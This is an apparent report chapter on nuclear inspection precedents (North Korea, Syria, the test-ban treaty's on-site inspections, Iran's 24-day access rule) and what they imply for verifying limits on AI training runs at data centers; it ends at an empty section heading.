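In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials look briefly at two places in the Yongbyon complex. The officials ruled one out. The other seemed to be a one-story building that held military equipment, but satellite pictures from its construction showed a lower story that looked like a waste store. Landscaping had since hidden that story. Pictures from that autumn showed another apparent waste store being buried. Workers had erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. The IAEA recognized the layout because it had seen a very similar one at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

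Blix first asked for an informal visit to the building and the buried store, thinking that North Korea would accept this more readily than a special inspection. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea objected because the sites were military and because the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt if they were relevant to the agreement, and that its own samples had raised the doubts. The second reply was especially strong because the case against North Korea's declaration did not depend on another government's intelligence, even though inspectors had used the pictures to decide where to look.

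### From the demand to the 1994 deal

Blix formally requested access to both sites on 9 February 1993, seven months after the first mismatch appeared. In a closed session of the Board later that month, IAEA experts explained the sample results and showed the satellite pictures. On 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent" without a vote and told Blix to report back within a month.

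North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during an American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Withdrawal would take three months, and Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then. He also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples. North Korea said it was willing to talk about the agreement, but not about special inspections. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

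The UN Security Council (1993) passed a resolution on 11 May that asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it, the antinuclear network WISE reported. It still did not admit the inspectors. According to a United Nations document, its atomic energy minister told Blix that September that the agency must not "unilaterally insist" on inspection.

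The crisis led to a nuclear freeze agreement with the United States, as Crail describes in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern power reactors. It did not have to settle the IAEA's questions about its past plutonium production until a significant part of the new reactors was complete. The deal collapsed before then, and the inspectors never got their samples from the two sites. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

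### What the demand achieved

The samples had exposed the false declaration before the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea's refusal was a clear violation in itself, so the Board did not have to decide how much plutonium was missing or whether North Korea was building a bomb. The refusal was also easier to establish than the hidden activity, which the agency could not have proved without the waste samples.

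But the demand could not get inspectors inside. The finding of non-compliance came 51 days after the formal request, and North Korea had known since September that the agency was interested in the building. By the time of the request, North Korea had landscaped the other site.

The NPT's withdrawal clause further weakened the agency's position. A state that can leave a treaty on three months' notice can respond to any demand by threatening to leave, and the other members may then care more about keeping it in the treaty than about the inspection. That is roughly what happened in 1994. The freeze was useful because it stopped known plutonium production, but it came from what Washington offered, not from any power of the IAEA. An AI agreement with a similar withdrawal clause would have the same weakness.

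### Romania asked for its own inspection

According to Crail, the IAEA had used special inspections only one other time by mid-2011. On 29 April 1992 Romania's new government asked for one after discovering undeclared experiments by the former regime. The agency confirmed that Romanian scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, as its director general reported in a document circulated by the United Nations.

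The inspection in Romania went smoothly because the government wanted to clear up its predecessor's record, and it would probably have let inspectors in without any special right. The case shows that the procedure can settle an old question when the state is willing, but not that it can overcome resistance.

### Syria, where nobody made the demand

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Within seven weeks Syria had removed equipment and demolished and buried the rest, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). In April 2008 American officials told the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it was a military building with no nuclear purpose.

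Despite the cleanup, inspectors found particles of processed uranium on their only visit, in June 2008. Syria attributed the particles to the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered unlikely. Syria then stopped cooperating and refused access to three other sites that might have supported the reactor.

Washington urged the IAEA to demand a special inspection in Syria, as did the agency's former head of inspections, Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. The director general, Yukiya Amano, did not demand one. Chaim Braun of Stanford University gave two reasons in *Nuclear Engineering International*. A poor result would have made special inspections less valuable in future cases, and an incriminating one might have caused political trouble inside Syria and in its peace talks with Israel.

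Amano instead relied on satellite images, purchasing records and the 2008 samples, and concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs (2011) reports in *The IAEA and Syria* that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers added the qualification. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Security Council was unlikely to act.

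Bruno Pellaud, another former head of inspections, told Crail that a Syrian refusal would have given the referral much more substance. He was probably right, since several states that abstained called the evidence inconclusive, and a refused inspection would have been a breach that did not depend on interpreting photographs. But it might not have changed many votes. Hibbs also describes deep distrust of the agency among developing countries, and Russia was protecting an ally.

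Later discoveries make the fear of a poor result look exaggerated. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that inspectors sampled the three related sites in 2024 and found that one still had a significant number of uranium particles, some of them consistent with an early step in making fuel. An inspection 15 years earlier would quite possibly have found them too.

It would have been much less likely to find the fuel itself. After President Assad's fall, the new government wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a site the agency had not known of. Inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 metric tons of uranium metal (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The agency also confirmed that the bombed building had been a reactor. On 9 September the Board agreed by consensus to end its 2011 finding against Syria (Zappei,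 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). As in Romania, inspectors learned the full story only after a new government chose to disclose it.

### Access at 24 hours' or 2 hours' notice

Iraq's hidden program had already persuaded governments that inspecting declared material was not enough. Their main answer was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it declares many more places, such as uranium mines and all the buildings on its nuclear sites, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to them. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there.

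The IAEA uses this right often. It made 183 such visits in 2018, or one every two days, up from 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The IAEA reports that 144 states had a protocol in force by June 2025.

The main reason for the difference is that to make a special inspection over a state's objections, the agency has to say that the state's information is inadequate, which comes close to an accusation. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from an American national laboratory, quotes the protocol's much milder rule, which lets inspectors visit nuclear sites "on a selective basis" to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. They don't need to suspect anything, and a state that receives several visits a year has no reason to treat the next one as an insult. Baker also says the political bar to visiting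 suspect sites is much lower under these protocols.

Complementary access might have helped at Yongbyon. Inspectors who were already at the Radiochemical Laboratory in the summer of 1992 could perhaps have asked to see the nearby building within two hours, before the dispute escalated. North Korea could still have refused, but the agency would have learned of the refusal months earlier.

The tool is weaker against a secret site far from any declared one. The agency can request access to such a site only to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot provide access may instead offer samples from nearby or another way to answer the agency's question. Most visits are therefore closer to routine inspections than to challenge inspections.

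Baker finds no known major failure where a protocol was in force, while the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Some of that difference must come from which states sign. A government planning a secret reactor has a good reason not to sign, and Syria had no protocol under Assad. In a September 2026 statement, *Syria*, Britain was still asking Syria's new government to conclude one (Farrey 2026).

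### Borrowing the protocol for data centers

An AI agreement could copy the protocol most easily at declared data centers. If a technical agency already had inspectors there, they could ask to see a neighboring hall or an unexplained electrical connection within two hours. Frequent small requests would give the agency practice and make a refusal more noticeable. To inspect a suspected building elsewhere, the agency would still need something like the special inspection, with the same risk that the state refuses or withdraws from the agreement.

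The agency would also need a way to find discrepancies like the one between North Korea's plutonium and its nuclear waste. At a declared data center, inspectors could compare the electricity used with the work the operator reported, and an unexplained gap would justify asking for more access. But inspectors would have no waste or particles to sample, so the comparison would depend on records that the agreement had required operators to keep.

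## The nuclear test ban: an inspection rehearsed but never launched

An underground nuclear explosion, like plutonium production, leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can sample. For most of the talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States insisted on the right to look for them on site. In early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was offering three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests.

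### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs could record an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the American negotiators wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Alexander Akalovsky of the State Department recalled, in an oral history from the diplomatic archive ADST (2016), that they would accept no plan without inspections. According to TIME's chronology, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20, then withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

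*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) explains that the United States had asked for one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such tremors a year, while American scientists thought there were many more, so the request ranged from 12 to 20 inspections a year. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, lowered it to between eight and ten in late 1962 because detection was improving, and by February 1963 it was seven.

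Khrushchev believed that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and Kennedy backed him in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The misunderstanding caused resentment. Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records that a Soviet official named Zhukov told the American editor Norman Cousins that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned down three.

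Seven inspections a year would have been a noticeably stronger deterrent than three, although the numbers look close enough to split the difference. If there are 60 unexplained tremors in a year and one is a secret test, inspectors who pick sites at random have a 5% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 12% chance with seven. If five of the 60 are tests, the chances of visiting at least one are 23% and 47%. A government could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the larger quota would still have deterred noticeably more.

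Dean also thought that a quota of two or three would in practice be a quota of one. A government could not risk having no inspections left, so it would always hold one back, and after using the first it would face a long argument at home about using another. The INF Treaty of 1987 avoided this problem with a quota large enough for inspections to be used freely. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised another way around it, a single quota covering several years, which neutral countries had suggested. Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), also describes a deadlock over what to settle first. Moscow wanted to agree on the number and leave the procedures for later, while the West did not think it could settle the number until it knew how inspections would work. The Western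 position makes more sense, since seven visits under tight escort could be less useful than three with free movement.

The two sides also disagreed about where inspectors could go. Khrushchev wanted to confine them to earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that a tremor in a region that did not normally have earthquakes would be the most suspicious, though he accepted that one might occur near a secret military base. He offered any reasonable precautions against inspectors spying on the way, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place.

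In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons for AI, Daley (2026) calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That is largely right. The American figure had a scientific basis in the count of tremors, but no seismologist could say why one in five was enough. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's officials also disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

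The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. Negotiators in Moscow then took only 12 days to agree on a ban in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Soviet Union went on testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992. Governments negotiating over AI may be tempted to take a similar shortcut by limiting only large, visible data centers and leaving hidden ones out of the agreement.

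### How a request works under the 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. Any member can request an on-site inspection of another, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the Vienna organization preparing to enforce it. The inspection's only purpose is to find out whether a nuclear explosion took place and, as far as possible, who was responsible.

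An inspection request may use data from the treaty's monitoring network, information from a state's national technical means, or both. The network monitors the ground, sea and air for shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. In November 2025, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2025). The CTBTO's head told reporters that the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more (Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, 2026).

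Every member can see the same seismic record, so a government can make its case without exposing a source, a risk that may have discouraged chemical inspections. But because a request must rest on technical evidence, a defector's account could not support one by itself. Under an AI agreement with the same rule, a government could not request an inspection based on the word of an engineer alone, even one who had worked on a secret training run.

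Unlike a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection under the test ban treaty needs an approving vote. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote in favor, so an absence counts against the request. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected one may vote.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The suspected state learns of it |
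| 72 hours after it is asked to explain | The suspected state must answer |
| 96 hours after the request | The council decides |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors reach the point of entry |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors send a progress report; within 72 hours, a majority of the council can stop the inspection |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends unless a majority of the council extends it |
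| 130 days after approval | The inspection ends even if extended |

The suspected state must receive at least 24 hours' formal notice, but it learns of the request earlier. If the process takes all the time allowed, the state will have known for well over five days when the inspectors arrive. Under the chemical convention, inspectors could already be inside an undeclared site by then.

The search area is also far larger than a chemical plant. It can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, because seismic data locate an explosion only roughly. Inspectors start with the least intrusive methods. Under the treaty's protocol, they may spend the first 25 days flying over the area, photographing it, measuring radiation, taking samples and listening for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they may add methods such as ground-penetrating radar and magnetic surveys. Drilling into a suspected explosion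 site needs separate approval from a majority of the council.

The inspected state can also declare restricted-access areas. Each can cover up to 4 square kilometers, and together they can cover up to 50, or 5% of the largest permitted inspection area. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. This is a fair compromise for a nuclear test, since instruments outside a closed area can still pick up tremors and perhaps gas from beneath it. It would be far too generous for AI, because the suspected 10-megawatt building occupies 2,000 square meters and a single restricted area could be 2,000 times that size.

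A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or sit on the council. These penalties seem unnecessary because an inspection already requires an approving vote, which a baseless request is unlikely to win.

### Why inspectors can afford to arrive late

Iraq cleared its uranium enrichment magnets out of Abu Ghraib within three days, but a government can't remove the evidence of an underground nuclear test that way. The explosion vaporizes and melts rock, opening a cavity hundreds of meters down. The rock above may collapse into the cavity and leave a crater at the surface. Even if no crater forms, the broken rock keeps shifting and causes small aftershocks, which become rarer over the following weeks. Inspectors can detect these aftershocks with portable seismometers and use them to narrow the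 search.

The strongest evidence is radioactive gas. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces xenon-133, and neutrons from the explosion produce argon-37 when they strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Neither gas reacts with the rock, so both can seep up through cracks. They also disappear at a fixed rate. After *t* days, the fraction left is

*f* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>,

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay. It is about 5.2 days for xenon-133 and 35 days for argon-37.

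| Days after the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 89% |
| 30 | 2% | 55% |
| 60 | 0.03% | 30% |
| 130 | 0.000003% | 8% |

Nearly half the xenon-133 remains if inspectors arrive six days after the explosion. By the end of an ordinary 60-day inspection, almost all of it has decayed, but about a third of the argon-37 remains. Argon-37 is also harder to attribute to another source, because nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon-133 too. Waiting can help at first, since the gas may take days or weeks to reach the surface.

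The timetable is therefore slow for a good reason. Its designers could calculate how much evidence would decay during a delay, and the inspected state cannot make the atoms decay faster. The state can still make the evidence harder to collect by testing at greater depth, sealing the shaft well, or choosing a site where the ground will not collapse. After North Korea's second test, in May 2009, the monitoring network detected no radioactive xenon, although its seismometers recorded the explosion clearly. Inspectors on the ground could have sampled much closer to the source, but they might not have found any gas either.

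Radioactive traces decay at fixed rates, but how long a training run's records last depends more on the operator's choices than on time. The operator can delete logs and checkpoints within minutes or keep them for years. Six days would be far too long to leave these records with a suspect unless copies were already secured elsewhere under the agreement.

### Rehearsals in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

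No state can request one of these inspections yet, because the treaty is not in force. It has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but it cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Eight never have: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. A ninth, Russia, ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

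The CTBTO has meanwhile practiced inspections in full-scale field exercises, the first in 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons, and the second in 2014 in Jordan, near the Dead Sea. Each involved around 200 people and an invented country suspected of a secret test. Semipalatinsk had real craters and contaminated ground for inspectors to examine, but Jordan had no history of nuclear testing, so organizers had to simulate the signs of an explosion. The first exercise exposed gaps in equipment and procedure that the organization spent the following years filling. In Jordan, inspectors could try most of the methods the treaty allows, though not drilling.

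The CTBTO planned to hold a third exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025, according to its *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. In January 2025 the Sri Lankan government was still preparing for it and expected more than 10 million euros in revenue (Sri Lankan Ministry of Defence, *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). In November 2025 the CTBTO announced that Namibia would host the exercise instead, without explaining the change.

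The Namibian exercise was due to run from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Summers's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* describes a plan for the team to enter through the port of Walvis Bay and work from a base in Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the team was to search about 900 square kilometers for sites that organizers had planted, and puts the cost of the exercise at 150 million Namibian dollars.

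These exercises prepare inspectors well for the fieldwork. Moving 150 tonnes of instruments across the world and getting them to work in a desert is difficult, and a team that had never done it would probably waste much of its first 25 days. The exercises teach them much less about dealing with a hostile host. A 2025 conference poster, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, points out that organizers can choose the location and make arrangements beforehand, so some artificiality is unavoidable. Namibia had almost a year to get ready after the announcement and wanted the visit to go well. In a real case, the most uncertain parts would be the host's cooperation and the 30 votes needed to send inspectors.

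### What a data center exercise would test

Organizers of a nuclear exercise have to plant the evidence because they cannot set off a bomb. An AI exercise could be more realistic in this respect, since the hosts could actually carry out a forbidden run at a data center and then try to hide it.

They would not need a very large one. By the arithmetic given earlier, 1,000 H100s reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in just under three hours. The exercise could set its limit at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and ask inspectors to distinguish a run 10% above it from one 10% below, or from ordinary inference. The hosts would know that inspectors were coming, but nobody would tell the inspectors what the hosts had done. The hosts should do nothing wrong in some rounds, to expose a team that reports a violation every time. With 20 rounds, half of them innocent, a team guessing at random would get 15 or more right only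 about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the method worked.

The delay before entry would be the most useful thing to vary. Inspectors could enter one hour after the hosts learned of the visit in some rounds, and after 12 hours, five days or a month in others. Organizers could also compare hosts who only delete files with hosts who replace storage drives and prepare false logs. Negotiators would then have a measured estimate, similar to the xenon table, of how much evidence is lost with each extra day. The results would apply only to the equipment and concealment methods tested, so the tests would need repeating as both changed.

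The exercise should also measure what the inspectors learn by accident. The British did this when they took a nuclear scientist into a weapons building and asked what the team could work out. The hosts could load the machines with an invented company's model weights and customer data, then have the inspectors write down everything they learned about the company. If the inspectors could identify the forbidden run without learning the company's secrets, governments would have less reason to refuse access.

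A small exercise would still miss some of the evidence from a large run. Months on 100,000 chips would leave many more repair records, checkpoints and witnesses than three hours on 1,000 chips, which would produce few hardware failures and involve only a handful of staff. Inspectors who failed in the exercise might therefore do better against a real violator. But inspectors who succeeded might do worse, because a government hiding a large run could prepare for months, and its staff would have more to fear from talking.

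## Iran's 24-day access rule and the dispute over removing evidence

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required any dispute over access to an undeclared site to end within 24 days of the IAEA's formal request to enter. The Obama administration said that nobody could remove the traces of nuclear work that quickly. Several former inspectors replied that Iran could, if the work was small or involved no uranium. Iran had already cleaned up some suspected sites by then, and inspectors later entered others, so both claims can be compared with actual results.

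### How the procedure worked

Iran concluded the nuclear deal on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of atoms that can fuel a bomb, and the others lifted sanctions in return. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and attached its text. Section Q of the deal's Annex I contains the access procedure.

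| Stage | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | No limit | The IAEA gives Iran the basis for its concern and asks for an explanation |
| Request and negotiation | 14 days from the request | If the explanation fails, the agency asks for access in writing, with reasons; Iran may propose another way to settle the concern |
| Joint Commission | 7 days | If they still disagree, the deal's members advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or by five votes of eight |
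| Compliance | 3 days | Iran does it |

The agency could not use access requests to interfere with Iran's military activities, but military sites were not exempt. Each of the deal's eight members, including Iran, had one vote on the Joint Commission. *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), shows that the commission needed no quorum. The United States, its three European allies and the EU held five votes, just enough to overrule Iran, Russia and China together.

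The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that the commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means" of resolving a concern, but the same paragraph of the agreement committed Iran to carrying out those means within three days. A more serious gap is that the means did not have to include letting inspectors in.

The 24 days applied only if Iran disputed a request for access, though many people thought every inspection would wait that long. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz explained this in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* (2015) and said that inspectors could still ask to visit a suspicious place at 24 hours' notice under the Additional Protocol. They could visit the declared enrichment plant at Natanz every day. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that defended the deal, added that the commission could vote on the first of its seven days, which would cut the total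 to 18.

The time between the first suspicion and access could also exceed 24 days, because the clarification stage had no deadline. Iran would learn during that stage which place worried the agency. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days* relays a Wall Street Journal argument that Iran could delay access for three months or longer. The missing deadline was a real weakness, although a delay that long is a worst case.

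The 24-day limit came from bargaining, and nobody seems to have based it on a measurement of how fast evidence disappears. David Albright (2015), a former weapons inspector in Iraq, told the Senate that, as far as his institute could determine, Iran had asked for three months and other negotiators for a few days at most. Still, the Additional Protocol had no deadline for settling a refusal, so the limit was an improvement on paper. It was to last 15 years, according to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*.

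### What each side argued

The administration had raised expectations too high. In April 2015, Moniz and White House adviser Ben Rhodes promised "anytime, anywhere" access, the same phrase that had caused trouble in the chemical weapons talks. In July, Secretary of State John Kerry denied ever discussing such access with Iran, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*.

Moniz's technical argument was better. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles. Unlike the xenon from a nuclear test, uranium hardly decays, since its two main isotopes have half-lives of 700 million and 4.5 billion years. Waiting would therefore not destroy the evidence, and Iran would have to remove the particles from every surface that inspectors might wipe.

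Suppose inspectors take 20 wipes, and each has an independent 5% chance of picking up a particle that the cleaners missed. The chance that at least one wipe finds a particle is then 64%. If better cleaning cuts the chance per wipe to 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. For small sites, much of the dispute was about how far Iran could reduce the chance per wipe in 24 days.

Moniz said in Politico's *Moniz* (2015) that Energy Department staff had tested whether the evidence could be removed by working with very small quantities of uranium and then trying to clean up, and that they had failed by a large margin. He concluded that Iran could never be confident of having removed everything. Robert Kelley, a former inspector, supports him on one important activity, turning uranium gas into metal parts for a bomb. In *Signatures in the production of Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) metal parts* (2016),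 Kelley describes many traces that this work leaves and notes that natural uranium leaves them too.

Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former head of inspections, agreed that Iran could not remove the evidence of a large plant in three weeks. He worried about a workshop of about 200 square meters where a team could assemble bomb components. He told reporters that Iran could take the equipment out in a night or two and spend the remaining time laying new floors, tiling the walls, painting the ceiling and replacing the ventilation. In Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged* (2015), he says the delay would do the most harm where detection was already weakest. Truthout's *Ex-IAEA Official Uses Misleading Claims to Attack Iran Deal* replied that even Heinonen did not claim that Iran could secretly produce enriched uranium, which had been the main argument of the deal's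 opponents.

Albright told the Senate that Iran could probably move and disguise explosive tests related to a weapon, a small factory making centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium), or a plant with tens or at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges. The last would need a building designed for quick removal, with equipment to contain leaks. He thought Iran would struggle to hide thousands of centrifuges, a reactor, a plant for separating plutonium, large-scale uranium processing, or explosive tests that used natural uranium as a stand-in for bomb material.

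The two sides disagreed less than their public statements suggested. Moniz's experiments used uranium, so they could not resolve the critics' concerns about work that used none. The deal banned several kinds of such work, including computer simulations of a nuclear explosive and certain detonation systems. According to Sherman's *Former IAEA Official*, Heinonen told a House committee that these bans were extremely hard to verify because the work had no easily detected signature. Albright and Heinonen (2017) later argued in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* that checking the bans required access to military sites.

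NIAC answered that work without nuclear material would not bring Iran closer to having enough uranium for a bomb. That is true, but the negotiators banned the work because a government that has already designed and tested the other parts needs less time to build a bomb once it has the uranium.

Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector* also argued that particles might show that some nuclear activity had taken place without showing which kind, and that no government would wreck the deal over that. This is a good objection to treating any trace as proof, but an unexplained particle also gives the agency grounds to inquire further.

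### What inspectors found at the cleaned sites

Both sides cited Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly developed centrifuges. Moniz said that the IAEA asked for access in February 2003 and negotiated for six months, and that its samples revealed nuclear activity despite a substantial clean-up. Albright also describes a delay of several months and says that the enriched uranium came from a ventilation duct Iran had forgotten to replace. Heinonen said in the Free Beacon that Iran delayed for two weeks, renovated the site completely, and left traces only elsewhere in the complex.

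These accounts conflict on the delay and on where the uranium was, but in all of them Iran renovated and inspectors still found uranium, which supports Moniz. However, the discovery depended on a mistake that Iran could avoid next time, and Heinonen had already listed replacing the ventilation among the steps a violator would take. If he is also right about the two weeks, a full renovation fits easily into 24 days.

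Iran went much further at Lavisan-Shian, a site that had allegedly housed a military nuclear program in the 1990s. According to Albright, Iran decided in late 2003 to eliminate the site, probably because it feared a visit by inspectors. Over many months it demolished the buildings, scraped away the earth and carted off the rubble. Inspectors found no nuclear material there, and Iran refused to let them sample the rubble.

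Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that some evidence survived elsewhere, in uranium particles enriched to 36% and 54% on vacuum equipment once stored at the site. Iran attributed the particles to contamination by the supplier, so they did not settle what had happened there. The case shows that a state can clean the ground if it is willing to destroy the whole site, but Iran had far more than 24 days, and its work was visible by satellite.

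The military base at Parchin, where Iran allegedly tested parts for a nuclear weapon, is the best test of the critics' point about explosives. By the time Albright testified, satellite images had shown three years of apparent clean-up work since the agency first asked for access. In 2015 Iran took samples itself while the agency watched remotely. FDD (2016), a Washington think tank, reports that the samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to connect the building firmly with nuclear work. They contained none of the explosive compounds that would have supported Iran's claim to have stored chemicals for explosives there. The agency rejected Iran's explanation but could not prove that the tests had taken place. This outcome favors the critics, although Iran had years to work on the site and some control over the sampling.

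In 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly urged the IAEA to go immediately to a warehouse at Turquzabad. He said it had held 15 kilograms of radioactive material, which Iran had since removed. Reuters reported in April 2019 that inspectors had visited, and diplomats later said that samples contained traces of uranium, according to Israel Hayom (2019). Heinonen and Pabian (2019) write that Iran gave no credible explanation. Heinonen had warned that 24 days might be enough to clean a site, but at Turquzabad traces remained after the contents had been removed and several months had passed.

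The agency next asked to see two more undeclared sites, and Iran refused for months. In June 2020 the IAEA's Board of Governors called on Iran to satisfy the agency's requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran then agreed in a joint statement, quoted by the Crisis Group, to open both sites "voluntarily". In return, the agency said that, based on the information it had, it was not seeking access to any other undeclared places. Inspectors found uranium particles at both sites, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA Found Uranium Traces at Two Sites Iran Barred It From*. Israel Hayom's *IAEA says it found uranium traces at 2 sites* (2021) adds that the sites had probably been inactive for nearly two decades.

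Inspectors visited three undeclared sites, including Turquzabad, in 2019 and 2020, and samples from all three indicated processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. This is strong evidence for Moniz's claim about how long uranium lasts, but weaker evidence about a violator who plans ahead because, as Albright pointed out, Iran had not expected to be caught at the earlier sites and so had not built them for a quick clean-up. A well-prepared site might be clean in less time than Iran spent on those.

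The 2020 dispute also exposed a problem with the 24-day deadline. The United States had left the deal by then, so the remaining Western members had four votes and needed Russia, China or Iran itself to reach the required five. The 24-day procedure was still available, but the agency worked through Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement and appears never to have started the 24-day procedure.

### From the American withdrawal to the end of 2026

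The United States announced its withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and took no further part in the deal's meetings, according to EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement*. From 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran was not keeping its commitments, and since February 2021 Iran has blocked the additional monitoring the deal required.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began the deal's "snapback" process, which restored UN sanctions a month later. The Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement* records that the EU reimposed its own nuclear sanctions on 29 September. In practice, the return of sanctions ended the deal and its 24-day procedure, although Iran still has a safeguards agreement. Iran and the IAEA had reached a new understanding on inspections that month, but it set no date for resuming them, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA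 and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025).

Another war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. That June, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said that an agreement between the US and Iran required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In October, Grossi was still asking for immediate access, this time at the UN Security Council, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

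Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, a gap more than 20 times as long as the old 24-day limit. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

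Iran cites security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information as reasons for refusing access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Its ambassador to the IAEA said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). After two bombing campaigns, Iran has good reason to worry about who learns what remains and where. But the four Western governments cite Grossi's statement that no technical obstacle prevents visits, and Tehran's insistence on a final deal first suggests that it is also withholding access as a bargaining chip.

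### What 24 days would have caught

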